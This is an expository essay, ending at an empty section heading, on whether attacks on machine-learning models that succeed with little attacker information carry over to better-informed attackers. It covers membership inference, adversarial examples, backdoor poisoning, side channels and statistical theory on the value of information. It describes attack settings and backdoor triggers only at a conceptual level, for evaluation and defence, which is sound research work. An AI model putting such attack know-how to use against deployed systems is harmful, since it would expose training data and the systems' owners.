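# Is an attack that works with the least information sure to work with more?

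## What an attacker may know, and how an attack is scored

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the program does well on example data. An attack is a deliberate attempt to make the model err or reveal something its owner meant to keep private. Researchers publish many attacks, partly to warn owners and partly to test defences. In *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) counted 164 against image classifiers alone, all designed for attackers who cannot look inside the model. Every attack rests on assumptions about what the attacker knows. Researchers often assume the attacker knows very little, reasoning that an attack that works with little information will also work with more. Others doubt this, because extra information often doesn't make real attacks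 easier.

*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) studied attacks that try to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, for example, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the training data learns that the neighbour has cancer. Models tend to be more confident about their training data than about other data, and earlier attacks exploited this by reading the confidence scores, the numbers a model attaches to each possible answer. The paper's attack sees only the label, the single answer the model gives. It estimates how much an image must change before its label changes, and uses that distance in place of the missing score. On CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes, it guessed membership correctly 88.0% of the time, compared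 with 88.1% for the attack that read the scores.

An attacker who has the model's parameters can match the label-only attacker by ignoring the parameters and running the same attack. This doesn't establish whether the attack they would actually build would do as well, or whether 88% is a fair forecast of their success rate. Choquette-Choo and colleagues compared the two kinds of attacker on models trained on 2,500 images from the related collection CIFAR-10. An attacker who used the parameters to measure the same distance did no better than a label-only attacker with about 2,500 queries, where a query is one input sent to the model. This result covers only one use of the parameters, and another might work better.

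### The parts of an attack setting

An attack setting is the set of assumptions about what the attacker knows, can access and can spend. Security researchers usually use the term "threat model", which also includes the attacker's goal, as in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019). With the goal fixed, four parts remain, and they can vary separately.

Attackers differ most obviously in how much access they have to the model. With the least access, an attacker cannot query the model at all. Suya and colleagues give the example of someone who writes malware to get past a victim's detector but cannot test it beforehand. An attacker with more access can send inputs and see the labels the model returns. The next level adds scores for the few most likely answers, and the one after that gives scores for every answer. With the most access, the attacker has the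 model's parameters.

Auxiliary data are the data an attacker holds besides the target's outputs, typically samples that resemble the training data. Suya and colleagues distinguish the quality of these data from their quantity. Quality is whether the data overlap completely, partly or not at all with the distribution behind the training data, and quantity is whether there are enough of them for the attacker to train a useful model. *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026) further divides quality into overlap with the actual training records and similarity of distribution.

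An attacker may also know how the owner built the model and what defences protect it. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) describes commercial malware detectors with a publicly known architecture, private training data, and a mixture of known and secret features (the properties of a file that the detector examines). It scores an attacker on knowledge of the features, the algorithm and the training instances, and on "leverage", meaning which features the attacker can change. An attacker can know the model in full without knowing about its defence. The weakest attacker in *ATHENA* (2020), which proposes a defence, has every parameter of the underlying model but is unaware that a defence exists.

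The last limit to specify is the attacker's budget, in queries and in computing. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!*, note that most formal definitions of privacy attacks leave it unlimited, although a definition can easily include a cap on the number of queries. Real attackers have to pay for their queries. At the commercial prices that Choquette-Choo and colleagues quote, their distance measurement costs about 25 cents an image, which is cheap for one person's record but comes to about $250,000 for a million.

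Most papers reduce all this to two terms. White-box access means the attacker can see all of a model's parameters, and black-box access means the attacker can see only its outputs. These terms work as names for levels of access, but they are too coarse to describe a whole setting, and researchers don't agree on what they mean. The US standards institute NIST (2025) counts the training data among the things a white-box attacker knows. Ge, Chau and colleagues (2020), in *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, point out that an attacker may have every parameter and still not know what distribution the training data came from. In that respect, such an attacker knows less than their "translucent-box" attacker, who knows the whole training process but lacks the parameters. They add that the parameters are more useful for fooling a classifier. The use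 of "black-box" is even less consistent. Ge and colleagues found some researchers using it for an attacker who can only query the model, others for one who trains substitutes for it, and others for one who ignores the defence.

Attackers can't always be ranked by how much they know. *Holistic risk assessment of inference attacks in machine learning* (2022) combines two kinds of access with two kinds of auxiliary data to get four settings. In one, the attacker has the parameters and fresh data from the same distribution as the training data; in another, the attacker has only query access but also has part of the real training set. Each of these attackers knows something the other doesn't, so neither is better informed overall. Whether success carries over to a setting with more information is therefore a well-defined question only when the settings are nested, meaning that each includes all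 the information in the one before. Labels, scores and parameters form such a series if everything else is held fixed, because an attacker who sees all the scores can read off the label, and one who has the parameters can run the model to compute the scores. The least-informed setting in a comparison is the one whose information all the others include.

An attacker with the least information may still know a lot. The label-only attacker of Choquette-Choo and colleagues sees only the labels the model predicts, but knows the model's architecture and the distribution of its training data, and uses both to practise the attack on a model of their own. The researchers left the study of attackers without that knowledge to future work.

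### Four kinds of attack

Much of the evidence on whether information helps comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs, often images, altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong but a person would still get them right. An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate which small changes will mislead it most. An attacker who doesn't have them can query the model, or can try a transfer attack, building the example on a substitute model and then using it on a target the attacker has not examined. Duddu and colleagues treat prompts that get past a language model's safeguards as the same kind of attack.

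The attack in the opening case is membership inference. Researchers define it as a game, which Salem and colleagues set out. A referee trains a model and tosses a coin to decide whether to draw a record from the training set or from the wider population. The attacker sees the record and guesses where it was drawn from.

In data reconstruction, the attacker goes further and tries to recover the training records themselves, and may do so by working backwards from what the model reveals. A generative model, which produces text or images, sometimes outputs copies of confidential training data or something closely resembling them.

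Profiled side-channel attacks come from research on cryptographic hardware. A chip that computes with a secret key gives off physical traces, such as small variations in power consumption, which the attacker measures to try to infer the key. In a profiled attack, the attacker first measures a similar device under their control, builds a statistical model of how its traces depend on the key, and then applies the model to the target. The measurements from the similar device are auxiliary data in the sense above.

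### Success rate and baseline

The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal under a stated scoring rule. Getting a photograph of a dog classified as anything but a dog is easier than getting it classified as a particular breed of cat, so "90% success" means little unless readers know which goal was scored. The rate also depends on the setting, including how much the attacker knows. Suciu's slides for *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* describe an attack that plants misleading examples in the training data of a malware detector, and report that hiding 90% of the genuine training set from the attacker cut the success rate by 50%.

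A success rate also has to be compared with a baseline. In an extreme case given by Salem and colleagues, an attacker must guess a personal attribute that has only one possible value, and scores 100% without looking at the model. Their baseline is the success rate an attacker would reach from prior knowledge alone. If P is the attack's success rate and G is the baseline, the attacker's advantage is (P − G) / (1 − G), which is 0 for an attack that only matches the baseline and 1 for a perfect attack. In membership inference where a fair coin decides whether the record is a member, G is 1/2 and the advantage is 2P − 1.

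By that formula the label-only attack on CIFAR-100, at 88.0%, has an advantage of 0.76. That sounds formidable. But Choquette-Choo and colleagues hold it to a harder standard, a crude guess they call the gap attack: if the model labels the image correctly, say "member", and otherwise say "non-member". When half the records are members, the accuracy of this guess is

1/2 + (accuracy on training data − accuracy on other data) / 2.

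On their CIFAR-100 model, the baseline reached 83.5%, which implies that the model was 67 percentage points more accurate on its training images than on new ones. If G is set to 83.5%, the advantage of the label-only attack falls to about 0.27. Anyone who knew an image's correct label and could send the image to the model once could have achieved most of the attack's 88%. The comparison between labels and scores therefore depends on the few points above the baseline, and a reader who sees only "88.0 against 88.1" will overestimate how much both attacks achieved.

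An attack on membership may be right about half the time over a whole population, no better than chance, and yet be nearly certain about a handful of unusual people. Many researchers therefore now report how many true members an attack finds while wrongly flagging almost no non-members. *OSLO* (2024) observes that existing label-only attacks do poorly on this measure and typically need many queries. The near-tie on CIFAR-100 was in average accuracy, on a model that had memorised a great deal, so it does not show that attacks using labels and attacks using scores would do equally well on the stricter measure.

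### Two meanings of "strictest test"

Researchers who say they use the strictest test can mean opposite things, depending on whether they are testing a defence or an attack. The strictest test of a defence is the best-informed attacker. Carlini and colleagues insist on this test, following cryptographers, who since the nineteenth century have held to the principle of assuming that the enemy knows how the mechanism works. They argue that a defence that withstands every attacker with full knowledge also withstands those with less, but that the reverse does not hold. Suya and colleagues have the least-informed attacker in mind when they call the setting without queries the "most challenging" one for an attack, as does *OSLO* in calling label-only attacks more "stringent" than those that use scores.

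The two usages are consistent once it is clear what is being tested. Analysts of cryptographic protocols look for both the strongest attackers against whom a security property still holds and the weakest against whom it fails. *Trust a Few* (2026) describes work that computes both for each security property of EDHOC, a protocol two devices use to agree on a key.

Problems arise when researchers treat a result from one test as if it came from the other. *ATHENA* includes an unaware attacker on the grounds that a defence that fails against it will also fail against better-informed attackers. This is a reasonable way to weed out bad defences, but it doesn't show that a defence that passes will withstand those stronger attackers. Carlini and colleagues call a pass an "absolute bare-minimum" and see no justification for studying the unaware attacker at all.

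Let V be the success rate of the strongest attack possible in a setting, whether or not anybody has tried it. V is the system's vulnerability in that setting, which is what a defender would like to know. Any attack that somebody actually runs has a success rate no higher than V, so a successful attack gives a lower bound. If it works 88% of the time, V is at least 88%, give or take sampling error. If ten attacks all fail, V is at least the highest of their ten low success rates, but it could be much higher, because the failures put no upper limit on V. Carlini and colleagues illustrate this with a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of producing even one failure, whereas an intelligent attacker would search for the failure deliberately.

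A failed attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. MemGuard, a defence against membership inference, distorts a model's confidence scores but leaves its labels unchanged. On a set of Texas hospital records, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that it cut the accuracy of an attack that reads the scores from 84.0% to 50.0%, which is chance level. Their label-only attack reached 80.3% with or without the defence. Anyone who receives the scores also receives the label, so the attackers MemGuard seemed to stop could still use the label-only attack. A case like this, in which the better-informed attack does worse than the less-informed one on the same target, is an inversion. The score-reading attack failed because its makers had tuned it on undefended models. Other defences have also failed under attack. NIST cites one team that bypassed 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples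 and another that defeated 13 defences.

An upper bound on V needs an argument that covers every possible attack, and a few such arguments exist. NIST describes randomized smoothing, which uses a classifier's most likely answer under random noise. For some inputs, it is then possible to prove that no change below a certain size will alter that answer. Differential privacy, a way of training that limits the influence of any single record, gives a comparable guarantee against membership inference, though Choquette-Choo and colleagues found it mostly meaningless at the settings they needed to match the accuracy of an undefended model. For nearly every other system, the published success rates are all lower bounds. So if an attacker with labels reaches 88% on such a system and one with the parameters reaches only 85%, the lower figure is no evidence that the parameters are safe to give away.

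## The case that success with the least information carries over

A backdoor attack plants doctored examples in a model's training data. The trained model works normally until an input carries a hidden trigger, such as a faint pattern in an image, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. In *The Eminence in Shadow*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) designed one such attack for three kinds of attacker. The white-box attacker knows the victim model's architecture and the distribution of its data. The grey-box attacker knows the task and the kind of data but can only approximate the architecture. The black-box attacker knows none of this and has to work from public models and synthetic data. Feng and colleagues call this data-free setting the "most restrictive and generalizable" of the three.

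"Restrictive" describes how little information the attacker has. "Generalizable" is an inference that an attack that works for someone who knows so little should also work for anyone who knows more. This inference has a long history outside machine learning, and its proof is short. But the proof is about V, the success rate of the best possible attack, and it holds only under conditions that published comparisons often don't meet.

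### The superset argument

Suppose the target model, the attacker's goal, the scoring rule and the budget are fixed. For a body of information I, let A(I) be the set of all attacks that someone with that information could carry out within the budget, and let V(I) be the success rate of the best attack in A(I). Let J be a second body of information that includes everything in I.

Take any attack in A(I). Someone who has J also has I, so they can carry out the same attack and leave the rest of their information unused. Every attack in A(I) therefore also belongs to A(J). The best member of a collection is at least as good as the best member of any part of it, so

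V(I) ≤ V(J).

Carlini and colleagues express this by calling white-box attacks a "strict super-set" of black-box ones, and they conclude that white-box attacks should do strictly better. That is slightly stronger than what the proof shows, which is only that the better-informed attacker can do at least as well. If a label-only attack already succeeds every time, knowing the parameters can't improve on it, and some extra information is irrelevant to the attacker's goal.

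The same reasoning applies to attackers' abilities as well as their knowledge. An attacker allowed to change each pixel of an image by a large amount can also change it by a small amount, so the success rate should never fall as the permitted change grows. If it does fall in a test, Carlini and colleagues conclude that the attack is probably flawed, and they are just as suspicious of a white-box attack that does worse than a black-box one. They can be this strict because they ask evaluators to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary, who will spend as long as it takes to find the optimal attack and for whom V(I) ≤ V(J) always holds.

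### Codebreakers

The practice of grading attackers by what they know comes from cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers. In a ciphertext-only attack, the codebreaker sees only encrypted messages. In a known-plaintext attack, the codebreaker also has the original text of some of them. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the codebreaker can choose messages and get their encrypted versions.

One simple cipher always replaces each letter with the same other letter. Given enough encrypted text, a codebreaker can work out the replacements from how often each letter appears. A codebreaker who also has some of the original text can read off the replacement for every letter in it. One who can choose a message to encrypt can submit the alphabet and get back the entire key.

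Each of these codebreakers can use the methods of those with less information. Anyone with the original text can ignore it, and anyone who can choose messages can choose ordinary sentences. A cipher that a ciphertext-only attack can break is therefore unsafe against all three codebreakers. Designers aim to withstand chosen-plaintext attacks because a cipher that does so also withstands the other two kinds.

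Even the best-equipped of these codebreakers starts without the key. Carlini and colleagues similarly let a machine-learning defender keep a small secret from a white-box attacker, who otherwise knows how the whole system works. The secret must be easy to replace after a leak and impossible to extract through queries. Random noise meets this test if the system draws it afresh for each input, but not if the system adds the same noise values to every output, because an attacker can then recover them by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

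### The value of information

Statisticians proved a more general result. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, studied when one experiment is at least as useful as another for every possible purpose. An experiment, in his sense, yields an observation whose probabilities depend on which of several hypotheses is true. Someone sees the observation, chooses an action, and suffers a loss that depends on the action and the true hypothesis. Any rule for choosing actions therefore has a list of expected losses, one for each hypothesis. Blackwell used a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, in which experiment α is more informative than experiment β if, whatever the available actions and losses, someone using α can achieve every list of expected losses that β allows.

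He compared this with a relation that doesn't mention purposes. Experiment α is sufficient for β if a fixed, possibly random procedure can turn the result of α into a simulated result of β with the right probabilities under every hypothesis. Blackwell proved that if α is sufficient for β, it is also more informative. The superset argument is the simplest case, where the procedure discards part of the result.

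He also proved the converse for two hypotheses and left the general case open. Sherman and Stein then settled it for experiments with finitely many outcomes. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof that removed this limit.

The converse also holds, so the superset argument depends on nesting. If no procedure can reproduce the information in I from the information in J, the attacker with I does better at some goal, however much else J contains. The attacker with J may still do better at the goal a researcher cares about. Ge and colleagues made such a judgement when they ranked the parameters above knowledge of the training process for fooling a classifier. They may well be right, but their judgement rests on knowledge of how people make adversarial examples, and the superset argument can't establish it.

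Membership inference chooses between two hypotheses, that the record was in the training data or that it wasn't. For such cases, Blackwell's 1953 paper reduces the comparison to two kinds of error, here false accusations and missed members. The information in J is at least as good as that in I for every purpose if, at every rate of false accusations, the best attack with J misses no more members than the best attack with I. For nested settings, the ordering therefore holds both for average accuracy and for the stricter measure that allows almost no false accusations.

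I. J. Good proved a version of this for a single decision-maker in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). Someone who maximises expected payoff can't expect to lose by looking at free evidence before acting. The expected payoff of any one action is an average over everything the evidence might show. Someone who has looked can pick the best action in each case, so their average payoff is at least as high as that of any single action. If the evidence would never change the choice, the gain is zero.

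Suppose 70% of targets are vulnerable only to attack A and the other 30% only to attack B. An attacker who can't tell them apart uses A every time and succeeds 70% of the time. If the attacker then gets a clue that names the right attack for 90% of targets, following it raises the success rate to 90%. If the clue is right for only 60% of targets, following it lowers the success rate to 60%, so the attacker should ignore it and keep using A. Good's theorem assumes that the attacker makes the best use of the clue, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who follows a poor clue and can do worse than one who never had it.

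### When one setting includes another

For attacks on image classifiers, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, worked out exactly what it means for one attacker's information to include another's. They represent each thing an attacker may know as an oracle, a device that returns information on request, and define when one oracle dominates another. The definition has three basic cases:

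- An exact fact dominates a list of possibilities that contains it. Knowing the target's architecture dominates knowing that it is one of ten.
- A shorter list of possibilities dominates a longer one that contains all of it.
- One answer dominates another if an efficient program, which may use random numbers, can compute the other answer from it. Scores therefore dominate labels.

The rule about efficient programs closely resembles Blackwell's sufficiency, but adds a limit on computing. This limit matters a lot for real attackers. In many encryption systems the public key mathematically determines the private key, but nobody can work out the private key from the public one in a reasonable time. Without the limit, everyone who has the public key would count as having the private key too.

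The domination relation orders only some pairs of settings. Fenaux and Kerschbaum distinguish three kinds of data: the actual training data, other samples from the same distribution, and samples from elsewhere. None of these dominates another. An attacker may have any combination of them, from none to all three, which makes eight combinations and 28 pairs to compare. In 19 of those pairs, one combination includes the other, and the remaining nine pairs have no order.

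A single paper can contain such a pair. Fenaux and Kerschbaum's survey lists two versions of an attack by Bose and colleagues. In both, the attacker knows the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and the optimiser (the procedure that reduces it). In one version, the attacker also knows the target's exact architecture and has data from the same distribution as the training data. In the other, the attacker has the actual training data but knows only a set of possible architectures. If one version works, the superset argument gives no reason to expect the other will. Success with either would carry over only to an attacker who has the exact architecture and both kinds of data.

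### What has to stay the same

An attacker who knows everything a less-informed attacker knows may still fail if they can't run the same attack. All three of Feng and colleagues' attackers can insert poisoned samples into the victim's training data. Someone who obtains a full copy of a model after training knows far more about it than the black-box attacker in that study, but can no longer change the training data. This person can't fall back on the black-box attack, so its success doesn't show that they would succeed.

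A thief with a stolen copy of a model can similarly lack information that every paying customer has. If the owner's live service also screens inputs or adds noise to its answers, the copy won't return the same labels as the service, and a thief who can query only the copy won't see the service's labels. Carlini and colleagues' checklist avoids this problem by requiring evaluators to give attacks access to the end-to-end defence.

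A limit on queries or steps can stop success from carrying over, even when the better-informed attacker has all the information the other has. Fenaux and Kerschbaum's oracles track how many queries remain, but the domination relation compares only the answers. It ranks scores above labels without settling whether 100 queries for scores are more useful than 100,000 queries for labels. Carlini and colleagues report that, with a typical limit on changes to an image, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps of calculation, while black-box attacks may well need more than 100,000 queries. If a researcher allows every attack 1,000 steps, the white-box attacker can't fall back on a label-only attack that needs 100,000. But a real attacker with the parameters could run those queries on their own computer.

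The goal and the scoring rule must match as well. Fenaux and Kerschbaum tried to compare published transfer attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that the attacks worked under different limits. One could change each pixel by up to 10/256 of its range, another by up to 8/256, and a third could completely rewrite 1,024 pixels. The success rates differ partly because of these limits, so comparing them can't isolate how much the attackers' information helped.

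Finally, the argument applies to one target at a time. If Feng and colleagues' black-box attack works on a certain victim, better-informed attackers who can also poison that victim's data can do at least as well against it. "Generalizable" may also suggest that the attack will work on other models and data, which the superset argument doesn't show. Feng and colleagues had to test that separately, and they report that their attack transfers well across models and datasets.

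### What a 40% success rate establishes

Suppose that a label-only attack succeeds in 40% of attempts and that all these conditions hold. The best attack by someone who has the parameters then succeeds at least 40% of the time, because that attacker can fall back on the label-only attack. If the 40% comes from 1,000 independent attempts, sampling error makes it uncertain by about three percentage points either way.

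This is enough for an owner who can't tolerate a 40% success rate to know that keeping the parameters secret won't solve the problem. But it is almost no help in estimating how much the rate would rise if the parameters leaked, because the best white-box attack could succeed 41% of the time or every time.

Only success carries over from attackers with less information to attackers with more. If every label-only attack anyone has tried scores 0%, the best white-box attack could still succeed anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time.

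An evaluator who has tried several attacks can sometimes raise the lower bound. Suppose that, out of 100 images, a label-only attack produces a working adversarial example for 40 and a white-box attack for 35, and that both work on 15 of the same images. Someone with the parameters can run both attacks on each image, check the results on their own copy of the model, and keep whichever works. They succeed on 60 images, so the lower bound for the white-box setting is 60%. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting success image by image in this way. This method doesn't work for membership inference, because the attacker can't check a guess. An attacker with two methods has to decide beforehand which to trust when they disagree, perhaps after practising on models of their own.

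Only a proof can lower the limit on an attacker's success below 100%, and a limit proved for the best-informed attacker also holds for any attacker with less information. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) rely on this in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*. Their attacker knows how the algorithm works and has every record in the dataset except one. They accept that this assumption may seem overly strong, but they want a limit that covers the worst case.

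Differential privacy usually comes with a number ε, where values closer to zero mean more privacy, and a second number δ, which should be tiny. When a fair coin decides whether a record is in the training data, no membership attack can be right more often than

(e^ε + δ) / (e^ε + 1).

With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, the limit is about 73%. The guarantee also covers anything computed from the trained model, including the labels it returns. If a label-only attack on such a model guesses correctly 60% of the time, the best attack with access to the parameters must guess correctly between 60% and about 73% of the time.

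Few limits are that tight. For the state-level data from the 2020 US census, where ε is 10.6, Kulynych and colleagues report that under a standard analysis, an attacker who infers personal attributes could gain more than 99 percentage points over the baseline. Their own analysis of the same data lowers the worst-case limit to 52 points. For an attacker who wants to know whether someone has a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the limit falls below 0.001 points. The true vulnerability may therefore be far below the proven limit.

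### Scarcity as a test of the attack

Another reason some researchers restrict the attacker is that a generous setting can hide a weak attack. *Profiled Side-Channel Analysis in the Efficient Attacker Framework* (Picek, Heuser and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument about profiled side-channel attacks, which recover a chip's secret key. Researchers in that field usually assume that the attacker can first take any number of measurements from a similar device. Picek and colleagues object that the attacker can then make up for a poor statistical model by using more measurements. If two attacks both recover the key, a test with unlimited measurements won't show that one needs far more of them than the other.

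They propose looking instead for the smallest number of measurements with which an attack still succeeds. In their example, an attack might count as successful if its guessing entropy, the average position of the correct key in the attacker's ranked list of candidates, is below 20. They also count the experiments the attacker needs to tune the statistical model, because reporting only the final version leaves out the work of tuning it.

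Certification bodies already score attacks partly this way. Picek and colleagues cite smartcard guidance under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of products. The guidance gives an attack 0 points for elapsed time if the preparatory measurements take less than an hour, 1 point for less than a day, 2 for less than a week, 3 for less than a month and 5 for anything longer. An attack that needs little preparation is a more serious threat because more people could carry it out.

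This argument doesn't depend on the superset argument, and it is hard to reconcile with the infinitely thorough adversary. Picek and colleagues note that an attacker who could always find the optimal attack might break a chip with a single measurement, and the chip's designer could then do nothing. They consider such an attacker unrealistic and ask what a capable but limited one can achieve. Their test therefore measures how efficiently a particular attack uses its measurements. It doesn't establish that the most efficient attack would still be the best with a million measurements, because an attack that does well with little data may gain little from more, while one that does worse at first may improve enough to beat it.

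## The case that more information need not help in practice

The superset argument is about V, the success rate of the best possible attack. Picek and colleagues point out that real attackers seldom find that attack and that more measurements don't guarantee better results.

Evaluators measure particular attacks, which can fall far short of V. Suppose V is 60% for an attacker who sees labels and 90% for one who has the parameters. If the first attacker's attack works 55% of the time and the second's works 50% of the time, the better-informed attacker has done worse, even though the superset argument still holds.

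The second attacker could have run the first attacker's method and reached 55%. Whether they would have depends on whether they knew it was better. Forecasting what real attackers will achieve with more information therefore requires knowing how they use it, and they can waste it in several ways.

### How information goes to waste

Some information is redundant because the attacker already has nearly everything useful in it. That may be why the membership attacks on CIFAR-100 did about equally well with scores and with labels alone. But the similar results don't establish redundancy by themselves, because they would also appear if the scores contained much more useful information and the attack failed to extract it.

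An attack can also use good information badly, as the score-reading attack did when it relied on MemGuard's distorted scores and ignored the accompanying labels. Attacks that use a model's parameters can have a similar problem. Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, call white-box access the most advantageous for an attacker, but they also test black-box attacks because these sometimes do better. They suggest this is because training a model on adversarial examples smooths its loss in the few directions those examples exploit and makes it sharper in others. An attack that calculates its direction from the parameters may then follow the smoothed directions and fail, while a black-box attack finds a sharp one.

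Extra data may not help if it comes from a different device or was collected under different conditions. Picek and colleagues note that studies of profiled side-channel attacks usually take all their measurements from a single device, whereas a real attacker profiles one device and attacks another. With more measurements of the first device, the statistical model may fit that device's peculiarities too closely and do worse on the second. Too much tuning can have the same effect. Long measurement campaigns are also a problem because temperature and surroundings drift while the attacker collects data. Using an example from a public side-channel contest, Picek and colleagues show that the correct key doesn't always stand out most clearly when the attacker uses every available measurement.

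Using new information can weaken an attack when the number of measurements is fixed. Suppose an attacker can take 900 measurements of a chip and takes them all at one spot where its signal leaks. Averaging 900 independent readings cuts the noise by a factor of 30. The attacker then learns of eight more spots that might leak and divides the measurements equally among all nine. Averaging the 100 readings at each spot cuts the noise by a factor of only 10. If the eight new spots turn out to be useless, the attacker has tripled the noise in the average from the original spot and gained no useful signal elsewhere.

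Finally, more information can improve an attack while reducing its measured advantage, if advantage is the gain over the baseline divided by the largest possible gain. Suppose an attacker guesses a private attribute correctly 80% of the time and the baseline is 60%, so the advantage is 0.5. Better auxiliary data then raise the attack's success rate to 88% and the baseline to 80%, and the advantage falls to 0.4. The attacker is right more often, but less of that success comes from the model. This doesn't contradict the superset argument, which is about success rates, not advantages.

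Redundancy is the only one of these problems that limits V. An attacker who misuses information, trusts mismatched data or spreads a budget too thinly could always have done better by ignoring the new information.

### Two sources and three attackers

Suppose an attacker wants to guess a secret bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. One source signals the bit correctly 70% of the time. A second source is right 60% of the time, and its errors are independent of the first one's. Four things can happen:

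| | Second source right | Second source wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First source right** | 42% | 28% |
| **First source wrong** | 18% | 12% |

When the sources agree, the attacker should follow them, which succeeds in 42% of all cases. The sources disagree in another 46% of cases, made up of 28% where the first source is right and 18% where the second is. The best rule is therefore to follow the first source every time, which succeeds in 42% + 28% = 70% of cases. Tossing a coin whenever the sources disagree succeeds in 42% + 23% = 65% of cases, and following the second source succeeds in 42% + 18% = 60%.

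All three attackers have the same information. An attacker who did not know about the second source would do as well as the best of them and better than the other two.

A third source that is also independent and right 60% of the time still doesn't raise the best rate above 70%. If the attacker takes a majority vote among the three, the rate drops to 69.6%. A fourth source of the same kind raises the best rate to 72%, because the attacker should then overrule the first source when all three others contradict it.

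The second source does have some value. When the first two sources agree, they are right in 42 cases out of 54, or 78% of the time. An attacker who can decline to guess in doubtful cases, and who loses a lot from a wrong guess, would benefit from knowing when they agree. Blackwell's theory implies that information can be worthless for one goal and useful for another. A new source of evidence about membership might leave an attack's average accuracy unchanged and still help it identify a few members with very few false positives.

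### Learning that gets worse with more data

An attacker usually has to learn from data how much to trust each signal. Some standard learning methods perform worse on average when they get more data, even if every example is genuine and comes from the right source.

Least squares is one of them. Suppose each example has 100 features, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The quantity to predict is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise with variance 1, and the squares of the true weights add up to 1. Least squares picks the weights that minimise the squared error on the sample. If many sets of weights fit the sample perfectly, the version studied here picks the set with the smallest sum of squares. Its excess error is the expected squared error on new examples minus the part that the noise makes unavoidable.

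With d features and n samples, the expected excess error is

(1 − n/d) + n / (d − n − 1) when n is at most d − 2,

d / (n − d − 1) when n is at least d + 2.

In the first formula, 1 − n/d is the part of the signal that the samples miss, and the other term is the damage from fitting noise. With enough samples, least squares misses none of the signal and only the noise term remains. For 100 features, the formulas give:

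| Samples | Missed signal | Fitted noise | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 50/49 ≈ 1.02 | about 1.5 |
| 90 | 0.1 | 90/9 = 10 | 10.1 |
| 200 | 0 | 100/99 ≈ 1.01 | about 1.0 |

Between 99 and 101 samples the expected error is infinite. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives simpler formulas for large numbers of features, without the −1 in the denominators. They are close to the exact formulas except near the peak. At 90 samples, for example, they give 9.1 instead of 10.1. The exact formulas follow from a standard result on the average inverse of a random matrix.

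Nakkiran explains the peak by how much freedom the method has in choosing weights. With 50 samples and 100 weights, many sets of weights fit the sample perfectly, including its noise, and some of those sets have small weights. With 100 samples, only one set fits. Near that point, each new sample mostly repeats combinations of features that earlier samples covered and adds only a small new component. To fit the new sample's noise exactly, the method has to put a huge weight on that component, which ruins its predictions elsewhere. With 200 samples, a perfect fit is impossible, so the noise in different samples partly averages out.

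In this example the noise is so strong that predicting zero, with no data, would give an excess error of exactly 1. With less noise, more data help at first. Nakkiran's own example has 1,000 features and noise with a variance of 0.01. By the exact formulas, its excess error falls from 1 with no data to 0.19 at 900 samples, climbs to 1.1 at 990, and falls again once the samples outnumber the features. Researchers call this shape double descent. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) analyses least squares in two simple settings and shows that the same peak appears if the sample stays fixed and the model grows.

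*Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* (Loog, Viering and Mey, 2019) shows that more samples can make an attacker's model worse even when there are many more samples than features. In one of its examples, the learner has a single weight h and predicts h times the input, and the right answer is always 1. Nearly every input is 0.1, for which the ideal weight is 10. One input in 100,000 is 1, for which the ideal weight is 1. A sample containing only common inputs gives h = 10, but a single rare input in a small sample pulls h towards 1 and makes the predictions for all the common inputs much worse. Larger samples reduce the influence of a rare input but are more likely to contain one, and at first the second effect is stronger. The expected loss works out about 24% higher with 101 samples than with one.

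Loog and colleagues proved that, for any sample size, there is a distribution of data for which one more sample makes a model's expected loss worse. Their result covers linear models without a constant term that minimise squared error, absolute error or hinge loss (a common loss for classifiers). The distribution can be different for each sample size, so the theorem doesn't imply that an attacker on any one problem will keep getting worse. It does rule out a universal threshold beyond which more data always help these models.

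The usual remedy is regularization, which adds a penalty on large weights to the error that the method minimises. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) studied a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*. For data like those in the 100-feature example, they proved that with the best λ the expected error never rises as samples are added. The best λ is the number of features times the noise variance, divided by the sum of the squared true weights. Here it equals 100 at every sample size. An approximation to their error formula gives an excess error of about 0.78 at 50 samples, 0.65 at 90 and 0.41 at 200. Tuning λ therefore removes the peak and gives a lower error than plain least squares at all three sizes.

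But the attacker has to find a good λ, and in other settings even the best one doesn't always prevent more data from increasing the error. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed a problem with one clean feature and one very noisy feature, where the best-tuned method has an expected error below 8.157 with one sample and above 8.179 with two. The noisy feature needs a heavy penalty and the clean one almost none, but the method applies a single λ to both. Loog and colleagues found a case in which a method that improved steadily with more data no longer did so once a small penalty was added.

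These results prove that more data can hurt, but they don't show how often it hurts attackers. Nakkiran and colleagues observe that large neural networks often improve steadily with more data at realistic sample sizes, even without careful tuning, and they leave the reason as an open question. The 24% rise also comes from a problem designed to produce such a rise.

### Falling back and checking

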